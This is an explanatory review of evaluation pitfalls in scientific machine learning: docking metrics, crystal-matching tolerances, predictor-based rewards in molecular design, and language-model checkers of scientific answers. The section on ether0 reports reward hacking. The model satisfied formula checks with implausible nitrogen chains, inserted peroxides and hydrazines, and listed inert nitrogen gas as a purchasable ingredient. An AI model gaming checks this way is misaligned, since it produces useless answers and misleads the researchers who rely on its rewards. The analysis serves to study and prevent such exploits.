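Deep learning seems to have caught up with the classical programs. *SigmaDock* (2025) describes a deep-learning method whose predictions are both within 2 Å and physically valid for 79.9% of the PoseBusters set. It reports that this is the first such method to beat the classical programs with the intended split between training and test data. However, the method uses the PoseBusters tests to help choose among its own predictions. When it chose without the tests, 82.1% of its answers were within 2 Å, but its validity score was 70.8%.

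Predictions can still be close to the measured structure without being physically valid. For *CORAL* (2026), 48.7% of predictions on 130 of the PoseBusters targets were within 2 Å, and 35.1% were also valid. More than a quarter of the predictions that passed the usual 2 Å rule were therefore physically implausible. CORAL's scores are not comparable with SigmaDock's, because CORAL was not given the protein's measured structure or the location of the binding site.

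The test set also makes a large difference. *PocketVina Enables Scalable and Highly Accurate Physically Valid Docking through Multi-Pocket Conditioning* (2025) reports that one method met both requirements for 90.6% of the Astex set but only 65.7% of the PoseBusters set.

Failed runs can also distort the comparison. *An accurate nucleic acid-small molecule docking framework via geometric deep learning* (2026), which tests docking to DNA and RNA, counts a failed run as a wrong answer. The program Glide returned no valid result for 16 of the 125 complexes, so leaving those out would have raised its success rate by about 15% in relative terms. The paper still treats 2 Å as the standard cutoff but reports results for cutoffs from 0.5 to 5 Å. *BridgeDock* (2026) also reports the mean and median RMSD. A few ligands placed on the wrong side of a protein can greatly raise the mean while hardly changing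 the median.

### When do two crystals match?

In crystal structure prediction, a model gets a chemical composition and has to arrange the atoms in a unit cell, the block that repeats to fill the crystal. The same crystal can be described by many unit cells, so a checker can't just compare coordinates. Most papers use StructureMatcher, part of the open-source library pymatgen. It reduces both structures to their smallest repeating cells, lines the cells up and measures how far apart the corresponding atoms are. The match rate is the share of test structures for which the model's prediction matches the reference.

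In *All that structure matches does not glitter*, Martirossyan, Egg and colleagues (2025) criticise how researchers use this software. The settings they usually choose allow cell lengths to differ by up to 30%, angles by up to 10°, and atoms to shift by up to half the cube root of the volume per atom. In diamond, this allows a typical shift of about 0.9 Å, although neighbouring atoms are only 1.54 Å apart. The software's default settings are stricter.

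The carbon-24 dataset contains 10,153 pure carbon structures. Martirossyan and colleagues found 4,250 distinct structures in it, using tolerances chosen to pick out genuine duplicates. The usual settings would leave only 3–4% of the dataset, or about 300 to 400 structures, so they treat many different structures as duplicates. The software also matches mirror-image crystals unless the user turns this off.

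The match rate also produces false negatives, because one composition can form several crystals, called polymorphs. Calcium carbonate occurs as calcite, aragonite and vaterite. If the reference is calcite and the model predicts aragonite, the standard match rate counts this as a failure. Martirossyan and colleagues propose METRe, which checks whether each reference matches any of the structures the model generated for that composition. On the cleaned-up carbon dataset, the same outputs from a model called DiffCSP scored 21.2% by the standard match rate and 98.2% by METRe.

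The higher number warrants as much caution as the lower one, because every structure in this dataset is carbon and each reference can match any of several hundred outputs under the same loose tolerances. METRe shows that the model covers the variety of known structures, but not that it predicts them closely.

### Which model comes first?

Martirossyan and colleagues also propose a score that combines the number of matches with their quality. It averages the atomic displacement over all the references and counts each missing match as 0.5, the largest displacement that the usual settings allow. If *m* is the share of references that find a match and *e* is their average displacement, the score is

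*m* × *e* + (1 − *m*) × 0.5,

and lower is better. On perov-5, a dataset of perovskite crystals, this reverses the ranking. One version of OMatG, a model from the same group, had the highest METRe rate of eight models, 85.1%, but its matches were poor, with an average displacement of 0.366. DiffCSP had the lowest rate, 57.7%, but an average displacement of only 0.072. Their combined scores are 0.386 and 0.253, which puts DiffCSP first and the OMatG version seventh. The group had tuned OMatG to maximise the standard match rate on this dataset, which helps explain why it produced so many loose matches.

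Changing the tolerances can also change which model ranks first. Rincón, González and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Assessment of Crystal Structure Prediction*, recalculated the match rates of four models under 571 combinations of tolerances. CrystalFlow ranked first in 445 of them and DiffCSP in 126. Many of the combinations were far looser than anyone would use, with angle tolerances of up to 85°, so these counts don't show how often real comparisons go wrong. Rincón and colleagues write that small changes around the usual settings can reverse rankings. That seems unlikely for CrystalFlow and DiffCSP, whose match rates at those settings are 22.3% and 12.7%.

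Researchers have been slow to change their methods. *Crystalite* (2026) uses the same loose settings, and *DSADiff* (2026) still compares each prediction with a single reference. *OMatG-flash* (2026) reports METRe alongside the standard match rate and urges others to adopt it. *Discovering Crystal Structure Prediction Algorithms with an AI Co-Scientist* (2026) also reports METRe and gives match rates both with and without counting physically invalid structures as failures.

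Rincón and colleagues measure the distance from each prediction to the nearest known polymorph and report the median, without applying a pass mark. On MP-20, a varied set of inorganic crystals, CrystalFlow had the highest match rate, their own model OPAL-CSP had the smallest geometric distances, and DiffCSP had the most accurate densities and simulated X-ray patterns. They had tuned OPAL-CSP with their benchmark in mind, so its lead on distance is not surprising.

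Geometric distance can miss impossible structures in crystals too. On MPTS-52, which has larger unit cells, FlowLLM's geometric distances were close to those of the other models. But it had put some atoms almost on top of each other, so its median error in formation energy was 3,264 electronvolts per atom, while every other model's was below 1. The energies came from machine-learned models, not measurements.

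## What goes wrong when a predictive model replaces the reference answer?

The crystal energies in that comparison were predictions, but the checker could at least compare each structure with a known one. A design question may have no reference answer. If the task is to make a drug ten times more soluble, the answer may be a molecule that nobody has ever made, so no database lists its solubility. Making the molecule and measuring its solubility could take weeks, which is too slow for training. The final phase of ether0's training alone needed about 1.3 million verdicts (434 steps, with 768 questions per step and four answers to each). Design tasks like this therefore need a checker that uses a predictive model.

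A predictor learns from measured molecules and is usually least accurate on molecules unlike them. Optimisation selects the molecules with the highest predictions, and a prediction can be high because the molecule is good or because the predictor is wrong.

Suppose a checker accepts an edited molecule if its predicted solubility rises by at least 1 on the logarithmic scale, and it is given 2,000 edits that don't change solubility. Half of the edits give ordinary molecules and half give unusual ones. The errors in the predicted change have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the ordinary molecules and 1.5 for the unusual ones. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the checker accepts about 23 ordinary molecules and 252 unusual ones. All 275 are false positives, and 92% of them are unusual. If the verdicts are also used as rewards, the policy (the model being trained) learns to produce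 more molecules like these.

### Three predictors that should agree

In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (2019), Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues tested for this problem without making any molecules. They took measurements of activity against three proteins and split each dataset in half. They trained a classifier on the first half and used a search algorithm to look for molecules that maximised its score. They also trained two control classifiers that had no influence on the search, one on the same half with a different random seed and the other on the second half. If a molecule scored highly because of features that make it active, all three classifiers should have rated it highly. Instead, the optimised score climbed while the control scores levelled off much lower, and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of one classifier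 and its data, and suggested stopping a search when the control scores stop rising.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the result but disputed the explanation. The datasets had only 667 to 842 molecules, of which 40 to 140 were active. They set aside a tenth of each dataset before training, added close analogues of those molecules, and found that the classifiers scored this combined set differently even without optimisation. For one protein, even the molecules that the first classifier rated highest, at 0.5 to 0.6, scored below 0.2 with the classifier trained on the other half.

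The gap during the search was no larger than expected from this initial disagreement. On datasets where the classifiers agreed better from the start, the problem did not appear. Langevin and colleagues accept that search algorithms may still exploit a predictor's errors and often propose molecules that are unstable or that chemists couldn't make. Whether the predictor is weak or the search exploits a good one, a high score is not good evidence of activity. The first problem may call for better data and the second for limits on the search.

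Docking scores, which estimate how well a molecule binds a protein, fail more obviously. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) describes a single run, intended as a warning, that optimised only the docking score. It produced greasy molecules made largely of carbon, which get good docking scores but tend to bind many proteins and dissolve poorly. Another experiment also rewarded molecules for which the planner AiZynthFinder could find a synthesis route, though such routes can include impossible steps.

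*The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models* (2020) tests a simpler remedy, which multiplies the main score by a synthesizability score between 0 and 1. A molecule with a main score of 0.9 and a synthesizability score of 0.1 gets 0.09. But the synthesizability score comes from a heuristic or a trained model, so the search can also favor molecules whose synthesizability is scored too high.

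### The rewards behind ether0

The table shows how Narayanan and colleagues decided which of ether0's answers to reward.

| Task | What decides the verdict | Plausibility filter? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict a reaction's product, or turn a name or description into a structure | Code compares the answer with the stored molecule | No |
| Propose a molecule with a given formula or functional groups, or complete a partial SMILES string | Code tests the conditions | Yes |
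| Identify a natural compound | Similarity of at least 0.7 to the stored molecule | Yes |
| Make a molecule more or less soluble | A solubility predictor called KDESol, and code for the other constraints | Yes |
| Propose a one-step synthesis | The Molecular Transformer predicts the product, and a catalogue lookup tests whether the reactants are purchasable | No |
| Choose the molecule with a given measured property | Code compares the choice with the stored option | No |

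Predictors determine whether an answer is correct in only two of these tasks, but those two supply more than a quarter of the training problems. Narayanan and colleagues thought no predictor was accurate enough for properties such as acidity, toxicity and scent, so they wrote multiple-choice questions about compounds with measured values instead. This avoids prediction errors, but it only tests whether a model can choose between existing molecules, not whether it can design a new one.

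The solubility questions set targets, such as a rise of one logarithmic unit, and often add a condition, such as keeping the molecule's scaffold. Training for this task took 167 steps, while every other specialist model needed at least 918, and ether0 gained no clear benefit from writing out its reasoning. A simple trick that works on most molecules would explain both facts. The trick could be chemically sound, since adding a hydroxyl group often makes a molecule more soluble, but we can't tell from the predictor's verdicts.

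### What the model did instead

In Latent Space's *Automating Science* (2026), Andrew White, who helped lead the work on ether0, describes how successive versions of the model earned rewards for useless answers, which researchers call reward hacking. The formula task looked safe because code can count atoms. But the model often met the required count by putting all the nitrogens in a row. Short chains of nitrogen can be explosive, and White told his colleagues that the six-nitrogen chains were impossible. One of them then sent him a new paper in *Nature* about a six-nitrogen molecule that chemists had made with great difficulty. White still regards the model's nitrogen chains as reward hacking.

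Narayanan and colleagues tried hand-written rules, machine-learning models and a standard drug-likeness score, but the model circumvented them. It inserted peroxides, which have two oxygens bonded to each other, to reach the required number of oxygens. It also added hydrazines, which have two nitrogens bonded to each other, to raise the predicted solubility.

Narayanan and colleagues finally adopted a filter that compares each answer with known chemistry. They collected molecules that chemists had probably made, such as those with a laboratory test listed in a database. They stored every ring system in those molecules, and every fragment consisting of an atom and its surroundings up to two bonds away. An answer passes only if all its ring systems and fragments are in the store. They call this filter essential for getting plausible molecules.

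The filter is better suited to the nitrogen problem than a simple rule would be. The blood-pressure drug losartan has a ring with four nitrogens in a row, so a rule against such runs would reject a real medicine. The filter can accept that ring because known molecules contain it. It would probably reject a chain of six nitrogens, because the chain includes a fragment of five in a row, which is very rare in known molecules.

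This approach also produces false negatives, because it rejects sound molecules that have a new ring system. It can produce false positives too, because a molecule made of familiar fragments may still be unstable, for example if two distant groups react with each other. The lookup uses a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored item but occasionally accepts one that is absent.

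Even with the filter, ether0 used too many nitro groups, which are common in real chemistry but often unwelcome in drugs. Narayanan and colleagues therefore removed many answers with undesirable groups from the data for a later training stage. In the last 50 steps of training, they also gave a bonus to correct answers without such groups. Their list of undesirable groups still included peroxides and hydrazines, which suggests that the filter had let some through. Answers with these groups were still marked correct, which is sensible because a molecule with a nitro group can be a good answer to a question about its formula.

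### Nitrogen gas as an ingredient

In the synthesis task, the model exploited the rules about which ingredients it could use. White gives this sequence:

| Rule about ingredients | What the model proposed | Why it was no use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The target with one atom missing, plus a way to add the atom | The starting material may be as hard to obtain as the target |
| At least one must be purchasable | The same kind of reaction, with nitrogen gas added | The gas is purchasable but does not react |
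| A purchasable one must take part in the reaction | An acid that transfers a single atom | The rest of the molecule still has to come from somewhere |
| All must be purchasable | White mentions no further exploit | |

The team had at first avoided the strictest rule because chemists sometimes order custom-made ingredients. Adopting it meant rejecting some reasonable syntheses. To reject fewer of them, the team checked the proposed ingredients against a much larger catalogue than the one they had used to build the targets.

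White describes these exploits from memory and doesn't say how often they occurred. The paper confirms the final rule and the problems with peroxides and hydrazines. Most of the exploits worked because the rules left out something the chemists wanted, not because a prediction was wrong. The atom counts were right, nitrogen gas is for sale, and a hydrazine group may well make a molecule more soluble.

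But these are the exploits a chemist can spot by looking. If KDESol overestimates the solubility of an ordinary-looking molecule, nobody will notice unless they measure it. So we can't tell from White's examples how often ether0 exploited errors in the predictions themselves.

### A reaction predictor that is right 64% of the time

Narayanan and colleagues tested the Molecular Transformer, which is used to judge synthesis answers, on ether0's own product-prediction questions. It answered 64.1% correctly, while ether0 reached 70% after seeing 46,000 training examples. The Molecular Transformer's score does not mean that 36% of the synthesis verdicts are wrong.

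The test consists of recorded reactions with known products, so the 64.1% estimates the checker's recall, which is how often the predictor recovers the product of a reaction that works. If ether0's proposals resembled the test reactions, the checker would reject about 36% of the sound ones. The proposals may be easier to predict, though, because Narayanan and colleagues tried to remove the Molecular Transformer's training reactions, which came from patents, from the test. They also built the synthesis targets by applying standard reaction types to purchasable building blocks.

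Because the test is made up of successful reactions, it gives almost no information about false positives, where the predictor outputs the target even though the reactants would not make it. False positives should be rare for reactants chosen at random, since the wrong prediction would have to match the target exactly. But the policy doesn't choose reactants at random, because it earns a reward whenever it finds a false positive.

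Suppose that 300 of 1,000 proposals are sound, and that the checker accepts 64% of those and 2% of the others. It accepts 192 sound proposals and 14 unsound ones, a precision of 93%. If the policy then learns to produce the kinds of unsound proposals that pass, and the checker's acceptance rate for unsound proposals rises to 20%, the checker accepts 140 of them. Precision falls to 58%, while the average reward rises from 0.21 to 0.33, even though the number of sound proposals hasn't changed.

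ether0's higher accuracy does mean that when only one of the two models was right about a test reaction, it was more often ether0. For reactions like these, the reward therefore comes from the less accurate of the two predictors. Replacing the Molecular Transformer with ether0 would not be an obvious improvement, because the policy would then be marking its own answers.

### What if the same predictor gives the reward and the score?

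ether0's test questions were new to it, but the checkers were not. For example, the plausibility filter applied during testing as well as training. The models that ether0 competed with had not trained against that filter, so some of ether0's lead on those tasks may come from having learned what the filter accepts.

The effect is easier to measure in a smaller system. In *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model called RetroRLFF to reproduce recorded reactants from USPTO-50K. They then trained it further with rewards that depended partly on a copy of the Molecular Transformer that stayed fixed during training. They used the same copy to calculate the model's round-trip accuracy on the test set. The table gives results for the model's first answers.

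| Training | Reward if the answer matches the record and passes the predictor | Matches the record only | Passes the predictor only | Exact match | Round-trip accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded reactions only | – | – | – | 57.5% | 83.1% |
| Preferred rewards | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 57.9% | 90.1% |
| Second setting | 1 | 1 | 0 | 48.7% | 93.8% |
| Third setting | 2 | 1 | 1 | 52.4% | 88.3% |

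An answer that did neither earned −1 in all three settings. With the preferred rewards, RetroRLFF beat the best competing model by 8.5 points on round-trip accuracy. Its lead was 1.5 points before the extra training, so most of the lead came from training on the same predictor that was used to score it.

The test set has 5,007 reactions, so the extra training produced a net gain of about 350 answers that pass the predictor but only about 20 that match the record. The new passes could be good alternatives to the recorded reactions, which is what Lan and colleagues hoped to encourage, or they could be the predictor's mistakes. Round-trip accuracy can't distinguish the two because both count as successes. The second setting is more worrying because it gave the highest round-trip accuracy but reduced exact match by almost 9 points. This result is also puzzling, because that setting gave the least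 reward to answers that passed only the predictor. Lan and colleagues say their results don't establish the mechanism.

They also asked experts in organic synthesis to rank answers to 131 test questions by feasibility, without knowing where each answer came from. The experts preferred RetroRLFF's answer to that of another model, EditRetro, in 67.9% of cases, and to the recorded reaction in 71.8%. This is useful evidence that doesn't depend on the predictor. But the experts did not compare RetroRLFF with its earlier version, so their preference can't show that the predictor's feedback improved the answers.

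There were also strangely few ties between RetroRLFF and the record. RetroRLFF's first answer is identical to the record for 57.9% of the whole test set, so if the experts saw its first answers, a random sample of 131 questions should have produced about 76 ties, but there was only one. Either the sample left out most of the questions where the model reproduced the record, or the experts ranked identical answers differently. In the first case, their preferences apply only to the questions where the answers differ.

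The experts may have been judging convenience as well as feasibility. They usually ranked the recorded reaction below the model's proposal, even though only the recorded one has been carried out. In one of the paper's examples, the model's alternative avoids a tin compound and its waste. A chemist could reasonably prefer that alternative without having better evidence that it works.

### What would an independent check add?

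Lan and colleagues leave independent predictors to future work. A second predictor could score the model's answers before and after the extra training. If the seven-point gain reflects better chemistry, much of it should also appear in the second predictor's scores. Scoring the earlier version is important because Langevin and colleagues found that two predictors can disagree before any optimisation begins.

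The second predictor should also learn from different data. In Langevin and colleagues' test, as the optimised classifier's score rose, the gap between it and the score from the classifier trained on the other half of the data grew to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap did not grow in this way for the classifier trained on the same half. Two reaction predictors trained on the same patents might likewise accept many of the same bad proposals.

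Another option is to reward only confident predictions. *Confidence is the key* (2026) does this for peptides (short chains of amino acids) meant to pass through cell membranes. It uses conformal prediction, which can return both "permeable" and "not permeable" when the evidence is unclear. A reward with partial credit produced the most peptides confidently predicted to be permeable, but the fewest distinct valid molecules. Conformal prediction's usual guarantee assumes that new molecules resemble those used for calibration, and optimisation can produce molecules that don't. The success counts are also based on predictions rather than measurements.

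Experts could learn more from the same amount of work by focusing on the answers that began to pass after the extra training. If they judged 80 of 100 randomly chosen ones feasible, the true share among all such answers would probably be between 71% and 87%. They should also grade some older answers, without knowing which are which, so that a generous expert doesn't make the new ones look good.

Expert opinion is less useful for solubility, because a chemist can't reliably spot an error of one logarithmic unit by looking at a drawing of a molecule. Somebody has to synthesize a random sample of the accepted molecules and measure their solubility.

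## How accurate are language models as checkers of scientific answers?

Most benchmark questions have a stored reference answer, so checking a response doesn't require a new measurement. The difficulty is recognising the reference answer when a model writes it differently. A language model can recognise that N-bromosuccinimide and `O=C1CCC(=O)N1Br` are the same compound without a hand-written rule. But it can also get such judgments wrong, and it doesn't provide a proof of its verdict.

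### What does the checker read?

A language-model checker receives the question, the reference answer and the response, usually with instructions on how to compare them. Some checkers write a paragraph of reasoning before the verdict. Zheng and colleagues use three verdicts: A for correct, B for incorrect, and C for a response that breaks off, repeats itself or refuses to answer. They tell the checker to compare only the final answers, ignore mistakes in the reasoning, and treat the reference answer as correct.

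Some checkers don't see the question. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses the official grading prompt of a science-olympiad benchmark, which gives the checker only the attempted answer and the reference answer. The prompt allows equivalent compound names and requires a YES or NO verdict. But the checker can't determine which unit a bare number is in, or whether the question called for a name or a structure.

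Some language models are given a worked solution to check answers against. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) describes a check in which SymPy compares the formulas first. The language model Claude Opus 5 then judges any answers SymPy did not accept by comparing them with a worked solution.

Prompts also differ on doubtful cases. The one in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes the instruction to answer "No" when in doubt. This should reduce false positives but probably increase false negatives. The olympiad prompt is more lenient, because it accepts numbers that agree when rounded to one decimal place. Read literally, it would accept 0.04 when the reference is 0.01.

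The simplest language-model checker is a general model, such as GPT-5, prompted to check answers. Developers can also train a model specifically for this task. Zheng and colleagues trained SCI-Verifier first on short explanations written by larger models, then with rewards for correct verdicts and a penalty for long outputs. It reasons briefly before giving a verdict. xVerify is a classifier that returns only a verdict, and CompassVerifier can work with or without reasoning first.

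Classifiers need much less computation. The classifier xVerify writes one token (a word or part of a word) per answer. SCI-Verifier-8B, the version with 8 billion parameters, writes about 490, and the general model Qwen3-235B writes about 4,600.

### A test made of disputed answers

Zheng and colleagues built SCI-VerifyBench (2025) to compare such checkers. It has 2,500 items, with 500 each from mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general question answering. Each item has a question, a reference answer, a response and a label with the correct verdict. In each subject, 350 responses are language models' own answers to the questions. The other 150 are reference answers that language models rewrote, for example by factoring a polynomial or changing a unit.

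The real answers came from a pool of more than 100,000 responses by eight models. Five language models judged the candidate answers, and Zheng and colleagues kept only those on which the models' verdicts differed. At least two people with a bachelor's degree or higher then labelled each of the most disputed answers. The final benchmark contains only answers on which these people agreed with each other, and the researchers favoured those where the people's labels differed from the models' verdicts.

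The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels.

| Checker | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | General | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 87.6 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 94.4 | 89.2 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5 | 82.6 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.4 | 68.8 | 84.0 | 88.8 | 89.0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 78.8 | 67.8 | 84.2 | 86.0 | 89.0 | 81.2 |
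| CompassVerifier-32B | 77.4 | 67.6 | 81.6 | 80.6 | 82.8 | 78.0 |
| xVerify-8B | 72.8 | 55.6 | 80.8 | 83.6 | 83.0 | 75.2 |

About half of the answers are correct, so a checker that guessed would score about 50%, and xVerify's 55.6% in physics is not much better. Physics was the hardest subject for every checker in the table. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to complicated rewrites such as series expansions.

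The overall gap between SCI-Verifier-8B and GPT-5 is small enough to be chance, but GPT-5 leads by 7.4 points in chemistry, which is too much to be chance. In Zheng and colleagues' results, the open-source model GPT-oss-120B also beats both sizes of SCI-Verifier in chemistry, which contradicts their statement that SCI-Verifier beats the open-source models in every subject. A general model may therefore be a better checker for chemistry.

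SCI-Verifier also had an advantage because it was trained on other items from the same collection. This probably doesn't explain all of its success, since it did about as well as GPT-5 on two other benchmarks.

### Why these are not everyday error rates

If five checkers disagree about whether an answer is correct, at least one of them is wrong and at least one is right. On a benchmark made only of such items, their average accuracy has to lie between 20% and 80%, however good they are on ordinary answers. The five models that selected the items for SCI-VerifyBench averaged 76.0% on it, which is close to that maximum. (The limit is exact only if they repeat the verdicts they gave during selection.)

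Zheng and colleagues used CompassVerifier-32B as one of the five models for selecting the items, but they did not use GPT-5. This may explain some of GPT-5's lead over CompassVerifier.

Huang and colleagues' study of rule-based checkers provides a better estimate for ordinary answers as a by-product. The study used GPT-4o's labels, and two people judged 200 of the general-science answers to test them. Measured against the people's judgments, GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.95. If about half of the answers were correct, GPT-4o's labels differed from the people's judgments on roughly 1 answer in 20. The judgments of GPT-5, a newer model, differed from SCI-VerifyBench's labels on about 1 item in 7.

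The sample is small and the two people were volunteers, so the true rate could easily be a few points higher or lower. But the three rule-based checkers described earlier did far worse on the same kind of answers:

| Rule-based checker | Recall, mathematics | Recall, general science | Precision, general science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VERL (mostly string matching) | 0.86 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
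| *Math Verify* | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.98 |

The mathematics column averages four datasets.

Language models aren't always more accurate checkers than rule-based programs. Huang and colleagues tested several small models, but only on mathematics. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general model, recognised 72–78% of the correct answers, while the rule-based *Math Verify* recognised 88–95%. The classifier xVerify-3B did better than both, with an average recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.99.

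When Huang and colleagues gave xVerify-3B only the answers that *Math Verify* had not accepted, its precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.78. Only about 17% of these answers were correct, which lowers precision, and the correct ones were harder to recognise. These lower figures are the relevant ones for combined checkers that use a language model only after a rule-based checker has rejected an answer.

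### The right compound, but not an answer

The rewritten answers in SCI-VerifyBench raise a problem with the labels themselves. One chemistry question asks for the SMILES string of N4-(3,4-difluorophenyl)-2-methyl-N6-prop-2-enylpyrimidine-4,6-diamine. The reference answer is `CC1=NC(=CC(=N1)NC2=CC(=C(C=C2)F)F)NCC=C`. Zheng and colleagues print four supposedly equivalent answers that language models generated:

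| Generated answer | Same compound as the reference? | Does it answer the question? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The name, copied from the question | Yes | No |
| The name with its parts in a different order | Yes | No |
| The reference string | Yes | Yes |
| `C12N(C=C(N1)C)C=CC(NC3=CC=C(C=C3)F)C=C2F` | No | No |

The last string is in the right notation, but it describes a different molecule. It has three nitrogen atoms and the reference has four.

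The first two answers are harder to label. Zheng and colleagues told their annotators to treat two answers as equivalent if each can be transformed into the other. A chemist can turn the name into the string and back, so both names are correct under that rule. But the question asks for exactly this conversion, and a model that repeats the name has not done it. If the question had asked which compound a reaction produces, the name would have been a good answer.

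Zheng and colleagues don't print the labels for these four answers, so we can't tell which criterion the annotators applied. The checkers are told to analyse what the question requires, which is a good reason to reject the names. If the annotators marked the names as correct, the benchmark would count rejecting them as an error. The same difficulty arises with a biology item that asks for an RNA structure in dot-bracket notation, because some of the generated answers list the paired positions instead.

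Many generated rewrites are not equivalent to the reference under any criterion. For a predicted solvent, the prompt gives "polar protic solvent" as another way to write ethanol, although that term also describes water. For a reaction temperature of 80 °C, the sample answers include "ice bath". People therefore had to label the rewrites, and some of the labels must have required judgment.

### How much of the remaining error is in the labels?

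GPT-5.4-Mini, a newer model, does slightly better than GPT-5 on SCI-VerifyBench. *AutoVerifier* reports that it scored 86.8% with the benchmark's own prompt and 89.9% with added checks written in code.

The combined checker's developers then examined 80 answers on which it still disagreed with the labels, 20 from each of four benchmarks. They attributed 53 to faulty labels, faulty references or ambiguity, and 27 to errors by the checker. If the same proportion held for SCI-VerifyBench, the checker's true error rate there would be about 3.4% instead of 10.1%.

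That is probably too optimistic, because the developers judged their own checker, could see its verdicts, and did not look for cases where it agreed with a wrong label. Even so, a difference of one or two points near the top of this benchmark may reflect errors in the labels more than differences in the checkers' accuracy.

### Two VerifyBenches and a VerifierBench

Two other benchmarks share the name VerifyBench. Yan and colleagues' version covers general, logical and mathematical reasoning, with 2,000 ordinary items and about 1,000 in a harder set called VerifyBench-Hard. Li and colleagues' version has 4,000 expert-level questions in mathematics and the sciences. Zheng and colleagues seem to swap the two in their review of earlier work, but the scores they report are for Yan's version. VerifierBench, a third benchmark, comes from the developers of CompassVerifier and has 2,817 items on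 mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning.

*AutoVerifier* gives these accuracies, in per cent, for Yan's version and the other benchmarks:

| Checker | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | VerifierBench | SCI-VerifyBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 50.6 | 70.8 | 61.5 | 46.7 |
| *Math Verify* | 67.0 | 76.0 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| xVerify-8B | 92.0 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 80.2 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6 | 87.9 | 90.8 | 86.2 |
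| GPT-5.4-Mini | 96.3 | 90.3 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

Exact match scores much higher on VerifyBench-Hard than on VerifyBench, probably because it rejects nearly every answer and about 70% of the answers in VerifyBench-Hard are wrong. A checker that marked every answer wrong would get a similar score. So 88% on VerifyBench-Hard is less impressive than 88% on a benchmark where half of the answers are correct.

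Scores for the same checker on the same benchmark also differ between papers. CompassVerifier-32B scores 78.0% on SCI-VerifyBench according to Zheng and colleagues, 85.3% according to Feng and colleagues, and 86.2% in the table above. For the general model GPT-oss-20B, Zheng and colleagues report 70.3% and Feng and colleagues report 85.0%. These differences are larger than most gaps between checkers within either paper. In Feng and colleagues' results, GPT-4o scores 86.0% and OpenAI's o3 scores 87.5%, so SCI-Verifier-8B's 86.3% would not stand out.

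The wording of the prompt explains part of this. When Zheng and colleagues switched to another prompt, GPT-oss-20B's score rose from 70.3% to 78.1%. On VerifyBench-Hard, the same switch lowered the score of the general-purpose model Qwen3-30B from 88.7% to 75.4%. SCI-Verifier-8B's score changed by less than one point on either benchmark, which is an advantage for anyone who has to adapt the prompt to a new task.

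It is also unclear how much reasoning helps. Zheng and colleagues found that their checker became much less accurate if they trained it to give verdicts without reasoning. But Feng and colleagues ran CompassVerifier both ways on SCI-VerifyBench, and the 32B version scored 85.5% with reasoning and 85.3% without. The 7B version scored slightly higher without it. Perhaps reasoning mainly helps models that have learned to use it for checking. Long reasoning has no obvious benefit, since Qwen3-235B scored 75.6% using 4,600 tokens per answer and GPT-oss-120B scored 81.2% using 110.

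### Too lenient or too strict?

Accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a checker makes. If half of the answers are correct, accuracy is one minus the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates, so

*J* = 2 × accuracy − 1.

GPT-5's score of 84.9% on SCI-VerifyBench corresponds to a J of about 0.70. It could get this J by accepting 30% of wrong answers and rejecting no correct ones, or by rejecting 30% of correct answers and accepting no wrong ones. Benchmark scores based on its judgments would be too high in the first case and too low in the second.

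Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that language-model checkers tend to accept too much. One of their examples is the mathematics test described earlier, in which a language model accepted at least 40% of the wrong answers. Some checkers even accept responses with no content. They also cite an exception, AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, so they may have been easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

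GPT-5 may also be too strict when checking science answers. It judged less than half of the rewritten answers correctly in mathematics and physics. If most of these rewrites were correct, GPT-5 must have rejected many good answers. However, the prompts that produced the rewrites also asked for approximations, such as *x* − *x*³/6 for sin *x*, so some of the errors may be approximations that GPT-5 accepted and the annotators did not. Separate false-positive and false-negative rates would show which kind of error was more common.

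### Does a second run give the same verdict?

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so it can give different verdicts on the same answer. Zheng and colleagues reduced this variation by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* instead uses the same settings for checking as for answering and has each model check its own answers. According to the paper, a stronger outside checker could change the scores.

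For their training data, Feng and colleagues collected 1.14 million answers and had three models judge each one three times. All nine verdicts agreed for about 94% of the answers, and for almost 96% of those from their main science source. The disagreements include differences between the three models, so a single model's verdicts must vary less between runs.

These three models therefore agree on most ordinary answers. Running a checker several times and taking the majority verdict can remove some of the remaining variation, but it won't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

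### Why nine checkers are not nine opinions

Different models often make the same mistakes, so taking a majority vote among them improves accuracy less than it would if their mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, three checkers that were each right 92% of the time would reach a correct majority about 98% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven model families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority opinion of 100 people. If *k* checkers have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

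*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent checkers. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. However many similar models Kohli added, the number could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

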